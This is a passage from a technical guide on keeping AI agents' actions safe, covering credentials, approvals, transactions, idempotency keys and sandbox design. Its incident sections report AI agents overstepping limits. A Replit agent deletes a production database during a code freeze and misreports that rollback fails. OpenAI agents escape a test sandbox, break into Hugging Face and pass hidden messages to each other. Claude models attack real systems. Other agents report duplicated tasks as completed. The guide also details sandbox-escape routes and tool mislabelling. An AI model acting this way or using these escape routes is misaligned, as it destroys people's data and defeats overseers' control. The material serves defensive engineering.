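A fourth hint marks tools that deal with outside systems. The defaults describe the worst case, so a host program should treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data. Many servers omit the hints, and host programs differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

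Whether an action is destructive is separate from whether it can be reversed. Overwriting a file is destructive but easy to reverse if the service keeps old versions. Sending an email deletes nothing, so a server can accurately set `destructiveHint` to false for an email tool even though nobody can undo its effects. A host program that requires approval only for destructive tools may therefore allow emails and purchases without approval.

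A malicious server can also falsely label a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only. A host program that skips approval for read-only tools would then run it without asking the user. Developers should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers, according to *Class ToolAnnotations* in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# library. One safe exception is to let such hints add restrictions but never remove them. If an unknown server labels its own tool destructive, asking the user for approval is only a small interruption. For everything else, the developer should record the effect class of each tool in the host program's own table.

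### Narrow credentials

The most reliable way to stop a tool from deleting data is to give it a credential that doesn't permit deletion. For example, an agent that only compares airfares needs an airline credential that permits only searches. The airline enforces this limit, so it holds even if every check in the host program fails.

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of investor Jason Lemkin's project. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then said that a rollback wouldn't work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

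Replit lacked a safeguard separating the development database, where people build and test, from the production database, which holds real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the company had started to separate the two databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

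The code freeze failed because it was just an instruction to the model. With separate databases and logins, the same command would have deleted only test data. The false answer about the rollback could have made things worse if Lemkin had accepted it, so a person should be able to start a recovery without going through the agent.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system for running model-generated actions. It stores the user's keys locally and releases only those a task needs, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack key but not the bank's. GoEX chooses the keys by searching the user's prompt for service names. This test is crude, because "tell Anna on Slack that the bank called" mentions both services but needs only the Slack key. A list of permissions that a developer writes in advance for each kind of task is less flexible but more dependable.

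### Dry runs and approval of the exact call

A dry run reports what a call would do without doing it. Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, already offer this for some operations. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services add it so that users can see the result of an agent's action before approving it. For example, if an agent tries to delete all bookings before a certain date, a dry run shows whether the call would delete 12 bookings or 4,000, which users can't tell from the arguments.

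The service has to support dry runs itself. A host program can't imitate one by making the real call and undoing it, because the service may already have sent emails or charged a fee. The data can also change between the dry run and the real call, so the service can return a version number with the dry run's result and refuse the real call if the data has a newer version.

When the host program asks for approval, it should show the actual call and not the model's description of it, which may be wrong. It also has to make sure that the approved call is the one it runs:

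```python
def run_with_approval(name, arguments, ask_user):
    call = json.dumps([name, arguments], sort_keys=True)
    if not ask_user(call):
        raise PermissionError("the user declined this call")
    name, arguments = json.loads(call)
    return dispatch(name, arguments)
```

The function converts the call to text before asking the user, then runs the call from that text, so generated code that still has a reference to the `arguments` dictionary can't change the flight while the user is reading. A real version of `ask_user` would also look up flight TP481 and display the route, date and price, since few people recognize a flight by its id. The price may rise after the user agrees, so `book_flight` should take a maximum price.

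An approval should cover only one action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to a particular object, action, destination and period of time. If Nora agrees to email the budget to Bob this morning, her approval doesn't cover a second email, a different recipient or the same email next week.

### Holding changes back

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. GoEX uses database transactions to let a person judge the result of the model's code instead of the code itself. It makes the model's changes in an open transaction, and the user either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. For files, GoEX gets a similar effect with Git, a program that records versions. Other users of the database may have to wait while the transaction is open. The paper describes the design but includes no measurements.

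A database transaction can't cover both an airline and a hotel chain because they run separate systems. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each class of action differently. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, and emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email back and reports it to the agent as queued. If the car reservation fails, Atomix cancels the earlier reservations in reverse order and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

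The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because a step had failed or the agent had chosen another plan, for example. The number that each method sent was:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undo actions only | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

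Atomix still delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older techniques also sent no invalid emails once the researchers configured them for the mail tool, so the benefit comes from holding the email back, not from Atomix's particular design. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer classifying each tool correctly.

In a second test, each tool call in a simulated shop had a 30% chance of a fault, far higher than a normal service would have. Agents using GPT-4.1 with Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without duplicates or leftover changes. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, while the rate for six other methods was 0 to 7%.

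Cordon applies file changes to a copy of the workspace and queues outgoing messages. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task, including which earlier results went into each message, and then releases or discards everything. In 45 risky workflows, an ordinary agent completed the harmful action every time. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped all of them. When every action was approved, tasks took 23% longer on average.

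Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and focused on harm that builds up over several steps, which Cordon is designed to catch. They didn't test Cordon against an attacker who could study the system and try again. Their rollback test is easier to interpret. In all 15 trials, Cordon restored the files well enough after a failed step for the agent to continue. Git's standard reset command succeeded in none of the trials because it ignores new files that Git isn't tracking. Deleting those files as well raised the figure to 12, and the remaining three failures involved changed file permissions.

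Holding actions back has two limits. A program can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened, so if the next step needs a ticket number, the agent has to buy the ticket first. And if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after the first has taken effect. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software on the agent's side can prevent this unless the services cooperate.

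### Undoing what has already happened

If a change has already taken effect, the host program may be able to compensate for it with a second call, such as a refund. Agents rarely have this ability. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

Choosing the right undo call is hard because it depends on information that isn't in the original call. Canceling a reservation requires its number, which exists only after the reservation succeeds. Moving a passenger back to seat 14C requires knowing that the passenger was in 14C, so the host program has to read the old seat before changing it. Someone else may also have taken the seat in the meantime.

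GoEX can have the model write the undo call for an action. For databases and files, it tests the action and its undo call on a small replica to check whether the second reverses the first. It also records which pairs worked so that, in the paper's words, the model can "be wrong at most once". Even one failure is unacceptable if it leaves a customer database deleted. Developers can avoid this risk by writing the undo calls themselves and letting the agent use only actions that have one.

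According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM, a 2025 system for groups of agents, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, a later system, keeps a list of the actions it has taken and has a separate agent reverse them, depending on a score of the problem's severity. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the compensating tool and fill in its arguments, since the model can invent either.

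Services could make their changes easier to undo. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a natural-language command line, proposes that each call return instructions for undoing it, including any deadline. For example, an airline's reply might state that the user can cancel for free until midnight. The host program could then warn the user at 11 p.m. or delay later steps that would make canceling harder.

Compensation doesn't erase the original action. A customer who receives a refund has still seen the charge and may have paid an overdraft fee because of it. The refund request can also time out, which leaves the host program with two payments of unknown status instead of one.

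### Limits on damage

Some actions will go wrong despite all these precautions, so the host program should also limit the damage they can do. It can set a maximum price per ticket, a maximum total per day, and a maximum number of emails or deletions per task. A prepaid card with 600 euros is better than a spending rule in the prompt, because the bank declines any payment above the balance, whatever the model writes.

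A limit on how much a command can change stops some mistakes that a list of permitted folders allows. In one of Cordon's tests, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work but deletes far more files than it should. Cordon applies the deletions to its copy, counts them, and discards them all because they exceed the limit.

A spending limit has to apply to the whole task. If each program may spend 300 euros and the agent writes five programs, it can spend 1,500 euros. The host program should also count a payment with an unknown outcome as spent until somebody has checked whether it went through.

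### Retries that buy a second ticket

Payments with unknown outcomes are common because networks lose messages. If `book_flight` times out, the request may never have reached the airline, or the airline may have sold the ticket but its confirmation was lost. The host program gets the same timeout in both cases.

Suppose an agency's agents attempt 1,000 bookings and 20 time out, but 10 of those 20 had succeeded. If the host program retries all 20 and every retry succeeds, it buys 10 tickets that travelers need and 10 duplicates. Software that retries failed tools automatically, as STELP can, would do this without reporting the timeouts to the model.

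| Policy | Tickets bought | Duplicates | Travelers without a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Retry every timeout | 1,010 | 10 | 0 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended purchase. The host program creates it before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry:

```python
def book_with_retries(order, arguments, attempts=3):
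    key = saved_key(order)     # stored before the first attempt
    for attempt in range(attempts):
        try:
            return airline.book(key=key, **arguments)
        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise RuntimeError("outcome unknown: ask a person to check")
```

The airline keeps a record of the keys it has seen:

```python
def book(key, **arguments):
    with database.transaction(lock=key):
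        earlier = database.find(key)
        if earlier is None:
            ticket = database.create_ticket(arguments)
            database.save(key, arguments, ticket)
            return ticket
        if earlier.arguments != arguments:
            raise ValueError("this key belongs to another booking")
        return earlier.ticket
```

For the 10 bookings that had succeeded, the airline finds the key and returns the existing ticket. For the other 10, it finds no key and creates a new ticket. The transaction saves the ticket and the key together, so a crash can't leave a ticket without a key. The lock makes a second request with the same key wait until the first has finished.

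Generating a new key for each attempt gives no protection against duplicates, while a key based only on the arguments would prevent a user from ever buying the same thing twice. A key that combines the task with the arguments avoids both problems. It also works when an agent corrects a faulty line and reruns its whole program, because the repeated purchase has the same key as the original. A retry is no longer safe once the key has expired.

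Without a key, the agent can look for the booking before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models and six simulated services. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
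|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strong models nearly always checked for an existing booking before retrying, which prevents a duplicate if the first request has already gone through. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of those runs. Checking doesn't help when the first request is still in progress, because the agent finds no booking and tries again, and then both requests go through.

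Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that an agent avoids both duplicate and missing bookings unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. A request may be lost or merely slow. Until a slow request finishes, every check gives the same result in both cases, so the agent must act the same way in both. Retrying creates a duplicate if the request was slow, but not retrying leaves the traveler without a ticket if it was lost. Waiting before checking helps only if the delays are short. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

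When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the models used keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key. In two cases the agent changed the key when it retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end. The host program should therefore attach the keys itself.

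Idempotency keys work only if the service checks them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small Llama models on 12 workflows in which the confirmation got lost. Plain retries caused duplicates in 53% of runs, and adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. Those three produced no duplicates. A uniqueness rule in the service's database can also prevent duplicates. For example, an airline that allows only one booking per passenger and flight will reject a second one even without a key.

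MCP's request numbers can't serve as keys. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) summarizes the July 2026 revision, under which a client whose connection breaks during a response must resend the request with a new number. The server may already have bought the ticket, and it can't recognize the repeat from the new number. The tool therefore needs a separate argument for the key.

If the service doesn't support keys, the host program has to decide when to check, wait, retry or ask a person. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models advice from a planning program. The models safely completed 30 of 58 simulated tasks with the advice, compared with 9 when a prompt only told them to look at the evidence. However, the planner had all the possible delays and outcomes in advance, and a real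 host program usually doesn't.

A safeguard can also make a model less careful. Li added software described as checking before each retry. In runs with a slow request, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help 3% of the time, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The software's check was no better than the model's own at finding unfinished requests.

### Measuring unintended changes

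Several other benchmarks compare simulated data with its expected state, as Ma and colleagues do. The multi-turn tests in Patil and colleagues' Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard do this after each turn. The evaluator runs the reference calls on one copy of the services and the model's calls on another, then compares the two copies. A model can therefore reach the right result with different calls. A separate check tests whether the model looked up the information it should have, because reading leaves the state unchanged.

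In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The evaluator compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected one, so an extra order or a wrong address makes the task fail. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for tasks such as shopping and sending money. Its tests check for the changes the task requires and for collateral changes, such as a deleted playlist the user never mentioned.

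Agents can do fairly well on these tests when every tool works. On part of tau-bench, Chen and colleagues' DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent solved 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90% with it. Faults lower the scores considerably. The small models that Sah and colleagues tested finished 84% of their workflows under normal conditions. Of the runs that succeeded normally, only 47% also succeeded when a confirmation was lost.

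Like snapshots of the host program's own data, these comparisons miss harm done along the way. An agent that charges a customer twice and refunds one payment leaves the correct balance. An agent that sends private data to a stranger may change nothing in the database. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), an agent can pass the state check with a correct report even if it never read the sources it was supposed to use. An agent can also retry a payment without evidence that this is safe, and avoid a duplicate only because the first attempt happened to fail. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores whether the retry was justified separately from whether it caused a duplicate.

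A more complete method is to record every action a service carries out, including those the agent later reverses. Li's evaluator uses such a record and counts a double charge even after a refund. The service has to keep the record because the agent's account is unreliable. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

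## Isolating the process that runs the code

Approvals, spending limits and idempotency keys work only if the agent acts through the host program's tools. If generated code can read the airline password from a file and open a network connection, it can buy a ticket without calling `book_flight`. A sandbox blocks this access from outside the code, so it can still work when a tree checker or an interpreter has let unsafe code through, as the ones in n8n and smolagents did.

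### What enforces the boundary

To use a disk or a network card, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxing methods differ in which software handles those requests and in how much the generated code shares with the host.

| Method | What enforces the boundary | What the code shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The kernel | The kernel and, by default, files, network and user account |
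| Container | The kernel | The kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The real kernel, through far fewer calls |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor | Hardware, and any folders or devices the developer attaches |
| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime | The process that contains the runtime |
| JavaScript isolate | The JavaScript engine | The engine's process, often with other isolates |

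A separate process has its own memory, but unless the developer restricts it further, it can open every file that the host program can. A container is one or more processes to which the Linux kernel gives their own files, process list and network, with limits on memory and processor time. Code in a container still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the code escape.

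gVisor, a project from Google, answers most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a second flaw. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, for example to read thousands of small files.

A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host. Small virtual machines such as Amazon's Firecracker leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they start faster and expose less code to attack.

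WebAssembly is a binary program format whose runtime confines each program to a block of memory and lets it call only the outside functions that the host supplies. Pyodide, a version of standard Python compiled to WebAssembly, can run in a web browser. NVIDIA recommends running the model's code in the user's browser instead of on the server, so that a harmful program can't reach the server's files or other users' data. But Pyodide lets Python code use the web page's JavaScript, so the code may be able to act as the logged-in user. A similar link between Python and JavaScript caused the flaw in Pydantic's earlier WebAssembly runner. The server also can't trust the results, because the user controls the browser.

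JavaScript engines can run many programs in one process, each in an isolate with its own memory. Cloudflare's *Codemode* starts a new isolate for each generated program. Isolates use few resources, but a bug in the engine could expose everything else in the process.

Start-up figures come from different machines and measure different things. A Docker container took 195 milliseconds to start in Pydantic's test. Amazon's specification for Firecracker allows up to 125 milliseconds before the guest starts its first program, which doesn't include loading Python. Varda and Pai put an isolate at a few milliseconds. Isolates are clearly the fastest, but given these differences, the other two figures are too close to rank containers against small virtual machines.

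### Setting up a sandbox

The choice of method matters less than what the developer puts inside. This function runs a program in a Docker container, with the settings in order of importance:

```python
def run_isolated(message, seconds=10):
    name = f"action-{uuid.uuid4()}"
    command = [
        "docker", "run", "--interactive", "--name", name,
        # 1. no credentials or special powers
        "--user", "65534", "--cap-drop", "ALL",
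        "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
        # 2. read-only files, with a little scratch space
        "--read-only", "--tmpfs", "/tmp:size=64m",
        # 3. no network
        "--network", "none",
        # 4. limits
        "--memory", "512m", "--memory-swap", "512m",
        "--cpus", "1", "--pids-limit", "64",
        "agent-python", "python", "-I", "/runner.py"]
    try:
        result = subprocess.run(command, input=message, text=True,
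                                capture_output=True, timeout=seconds)
        return result.stdout
    finally:
        # 5. disposal
        subprocess.run(["docker", "rm", "--force", name])
```

`agent-python` stands for an image, the stored files from which Docker creates the container. `runner.py` reads and executes the generated code.

The first step is to keep credentials away from the code, because an escape does far less damage if there is nothing to steal. Docker doesn't copy the host program's environment variables into a container unless the developer asks for it. Python's `subprocess` module passes all of them to a child process by default, so a developer who runs the code that way has to supply a clean set. The container also shouldn't include the user's home folder, which often holds keys, or the socket that controls Docker, because code can use that socket to start a second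 container with access to the whole machine. Any credential that has to go inside should have narrow permissions and expire soon. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

The files are read-only, so a program can't alter the Python installation or `runner.py`. It can write up to 64 MB in `/tmp`, which disappears with the container. If the agent has to produce a file, such as an itinerary, the host program should copy out only the expected file and treat it as data.

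Turning off the network stops code from sending data out and from reaching the internal addresses where many cloud machines get credentials. Developers can install packages when they build the image, so the code rarely needs a connection while it runs. Cloudflare blocks outside connections by default, and developers who need some can route them through a service that filters them.

The limit of 64 processes stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself. After ten seconds, `subprocess.run` kills the `docker` command, but the container keeps running because it belongs to Docker's background service, so the last line removes it explicitly. In this version, `capture_output` still stores everything the code prints in the host program's memory, and a program that prints endlessly could exhaust that memory. A real host program should stop reading output after a fixed amount.

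Cloudflare's default time limit is 30 seconds. Its alternative for browsers runs code in an isolated frame within the page, where the timer can't interrupt an endless loop because the loop blocks the part of the browser that would process the timer.

Discarding the environment after each program runs prevents that program from leaving something for the next, such as a changed file or a process that waits for another user's data. An agent that needs to keep values between programs can pass them as text, as with the `keep` dictionary earlier.

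### Calling tools from inside

A program without a network or a password can't book a flight by itself. It has to send a message to the host program, which makes the booking. In Codemode, the travel program might look like this:

```javascript
async () => {
  const flights = await codemode.search_flights(
    { origin: "OSL", destination: "LIS", date: "2027-03-14" });
  const cheapest = flights.reduce(
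    (a, b) => b.price < a.price ? b : a);
  return await codemode.book_flight(
    { flight_id: cheapest.id, seats: 1 });
}
```

Inside the isolate, `codemode` is a proxy that turns each call into a message with the tool's name and arguments. The message travels over Cloudflare's internal channel for calls between programs, so the call works even though the network is off. On the host, a dispatcher runs the real `search_flights` and sends back the list. Cloudflare collects anything the program logs and returns it with the result.

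The host program has to validate each message as if an attacker had written it. In Python, the receiving end could look like this:

```python
def answer(text, calls_so_far):
    if len(text) > 100_000 or calls_so_far >= 50:
        raise RuntimeError("stop this sandbox")
    match json.loads(text):
        case {"tool": str(name), "arguments": dict(arguments)}:
            return json.dumps({"result": dispatch(name, arguments)})
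    raise ValueError("malformed request")
```

`dispatch` is the function from the section on parsing. Approvals, spending limits and idempotency keys also belong in the host program. Checks inside the sandbox can't replace them, because generated code can skip the proxy and write its own messages. If the host program checks everything, skipping the proxy doesn't bypass any checks.

Codemode uses each tool's schema to generate type definitions that help the model write correct calls. These types don't exist when the JavaScript runs, so they don't stop a program from requesting 900 seats. The developer should make the tool itself check that the number is within range.

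The airline's password stays with the host program's `book_flight`. Cloudflare has a wrapper for web services that works this way. The generated code supplies a path such as `/bookings`, and a function on the host side adds the access token and sends the request. In Cloudflare's example, that function joins the path to a fixed server name, so developers who copy it should first check that the path begins with a slash. Otherwise, text from the sandbox could extend the server name and send the token to a different server. Error messages can also expose the token, since they sometimes include the full request.

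### Assumptions that failed in 2026

Several sandboxes failed in 2026 because their developers were wrong about what lay outside.

Coding agents can usually write anywhere in the project folder and nowhere else, on the assumption that files in the folder are only data. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. For example, an agent in Cursor could modify the copy of the Python interpreter that a project often contains. The editor's Python extension, which wasn't in the sandbox, then ran that copy while looking for available interpreters.

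Other findings involve mistakes described in earlier sections. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything by default and blocked only what was on a denylist. Codex skipped approval for a Git command because the command's name suggested it was read-only, although some of its options write files. Three of the tools could let an agent reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with more privileges than the agent.

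Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, but the vendors' responses largely support its findings. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) lists fixes in Cursor 3.0.0 and 3.1.2 and in Codex 0.95.0. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered them hard to exploit, and Pillar's posts list no fix. In response to the Docker problem, Cursor changed its product, OpenAI called the report informational, and the Gemini CLI team referred to its documentation.

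Hiding a few known configuration files from the agent amounts to another denylist. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. Recording which files the agent writes would make the approval requirement easier to enforce.

A network allowlist keeps data contained only if the approved servers don't pass it on. AIR, a security start-up, found a way to get data past the allowlist in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a specially made digital certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass on data. The sandbox's filter didn't block this because the sandbox never contacted the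 attacker's server itself. In mid-October, AIR told Smalley that Vercel needed time to work out a fix, and that AIR had found no sign of real attacks but couldn't rule them out. If the code needs only a few kinds of request, a host-side tool is safer than an open connection to an approved server, because the tool can check each request's content as well as its destination.

#### OpenAI's shared package service

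In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an environment for testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied software packages and could fetch them from outside. Blocking direct connections had been assumed to be enough.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine running its container. When network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, it used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the service connect instead. Over the following days, agents looking for the answers to their test collected login details that people had exposed online. They used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download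 four private code repositories.

Agents in separate tests also used Artifactory to leave each other messages. At first they wrote files there with a credential that many of the containers shared. From 8 July they put the messages in folder names instead. The messages contained passwords and methods that one agent had discovered and others could use.

A monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious scanning on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that someone had taken over a copy of Artifactory with administrator rights. They took that copy offline, blocked the vulnerable paths and removed the shared credential from new work. These changes removed the known flaws, but agents could still reach the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were using a different flaw in it.

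OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines. It places one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the cluster, so a mistake in one shouldn't let code reach the outside network. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. The developer of a smaller host program can do the equivalent by listing everything the sandbox can contact, including package mirrors, caches and logging services, and checking what each of those could contact.

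#### Machines that weren't sealed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations. They didn't need to escape because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, despite a prompt stating that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had noticed the misconfiguration.

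The false statement in the prompt made the problem worse because it led the models to mistake real systems for parts of the exercise. In one run, Claude published a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of the three models stopped when it realized that its target was real, but an older one continued after realizing the same thing.

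Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a single attempt to open an outside connection would have revealed it immediately. Searching the records afterwards was also unreliable, as Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed.

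Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules require evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts must also say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, while the claim would be false.

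A host program can run the same kind of check whenever it starts:

```python
PROBES = {
    "network": "import socket; socket.create_connection(('1.1.1.1', 443), 3)",
    "files": "open('/runner.py', 'a')",
}

for name, source in PROBES.items():
    if probe_succeeds(source):
        raise SystemExit(f"the sandbox allows access to {name}")
```

`probe_succeeds` runs the line in a new sandbox and reports whether it finished without an error. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because code may use routes that the probe didn't test, such as OpenAI's package service.

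The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a cyber test. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet to make the test realistic and had disabled some safety filters. No sandbox failed, because none was meant to block those connections. The testers had relied on the agents to stay within their task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened its internet controls, began to monitor tests as they run, and redesigned some of them before it resumed most of its work in the autumn.

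Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a disagreement among AI labs over whether to connect cybersecurity tests to the internet, since an isolated test may not show how a model behaves in the real world. This trade-off doesn't arise for an AI travel agent, because its sandbox needs only the search and booking tools.

### When the model can find the flaw

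Developers have long treated escapes from a well-maintained sandbox as rare, because finding one takes an expert a lot of time. A prompt injection also had to contain a ready-made attack. If the model is good at finding flaws, a short instruction to escape may be enough, and a model pursuing its own goal needs no instruction. The model can inspect the sandbox from inside, try something, read the error message and try again.

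In the July incident that OpenAI documented, agents noticed on the 19th that the Linux kernel they were running on had a recently published flaw. They found existing attack code, adapted it to the machine, and used it to escape a container and take control of its host. A container shares the host's kernel, so it stays secure only until the next serious kernel flaw becomes public, unless the operator installs the fix before an agent exploits the flaw.

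Virtual machines can also fail to contain an agent. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that the company Accomplish AI used a kernel flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. A flaw in the guest's kernel should normally give an attacker control of only the guest. The researchers' advice to restrict folder access suggests that folders shared with the Mac contributed to the escape, in which case the virtual machine's isolation was limited by what it shared. Because researchers guided the agent, the case is more useful as evidence about the virtual machine's isolation than about the model.

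In March 2026 the AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from real systems. DIGIT reports that leading models frequently escaped when the container had misconfigurations that easily arise in developers' tools and quick prototypes. One model found an escape route of its own.

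SecurityWeek reports that a newer model, Astra, broke out of a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's tests and ran commands on the underlying machine. NVIDIA's design depends on that kind of sandbox to protect the user's computer. In a separate test, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it.

The broadest independent result comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers didn't know about.

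The conditions favored the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A company network also has more to attack than a small sandbox with no passwords and no network access. Developers therefore can't use the result to estimate how often these models would escape from a sandbox such as a Firecracker virtual machine. But the result does show that a boundary may be unsafe even when nobody on the team knows a way through it.

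GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A ten-second limit on each program doesn't prevent a run that long, because an agent can continue its search in the next program. The host program should also set a limit for the whole task, and count failed connections and refused calls across all the programs in that task.

An alert should also stop the agent, because OpenAI's first alert in June changed nothing. Anthropic now runs a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

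Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the tested model attack the sandbox first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This should find many mistakes with little effort. But the model could leave an escape route out of its findings to use later, so other models and human testers should also look for flaws.

Impossible tasks make escape attempts more likely. The test that OpenAI was running had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In an ordinary product, a broken tool or a missing file could have the same effect. The host program can reduce this risk by checking that its tools work and by giving the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck.

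Instructions help too. In OpenAI's early experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products made attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. But the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. When an agent runs millions of times, a 100-fold reduction still leaves some attempts that the sandbox has to stop.

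### How much isolation an agent needs

Isolation requires start-up time, memory and engineering work. If a task runs 20 programs and each gets a new container that takes 195 milliseconds to start, the containers add about four seconds. Using 20 new Monty sessions instead would add 16 milliseconds in total. The four-second delay is often small compared with the time taken by 20 passes through a large model. A host program can hide most of the delay by starting each container in advance and discarding it after one use, but the container occupies memory while it waits.

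The engineering work is harder to avoid. NVIDIA prefers WebAssembly because it considers small virtual machines demanding in both resources and engineering, though it gives no measurements. Someone has to build the images, install security fixes and connect the tools. A rented service takes over much of this work, but the customer then depends on the provider to fix flaws like the one at Vercel.

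Lighter methods are enough for many agents:

| What the agent runs | Lightest reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Single calls with fixed arguments | A dispatch table, because no generated code runs |
| Short programs that mostly call tools | Monty in a restricted worker process, or a JavaScript isolate |
| Python with packages, on the developer's own data | A container with the settings above |
| Python with packages, on strangers' text or for several customers | gVisor or a small virtual machine |
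| Open-ended work by a model that is strong at hacking | A small virtual machine with separate network controls around it |

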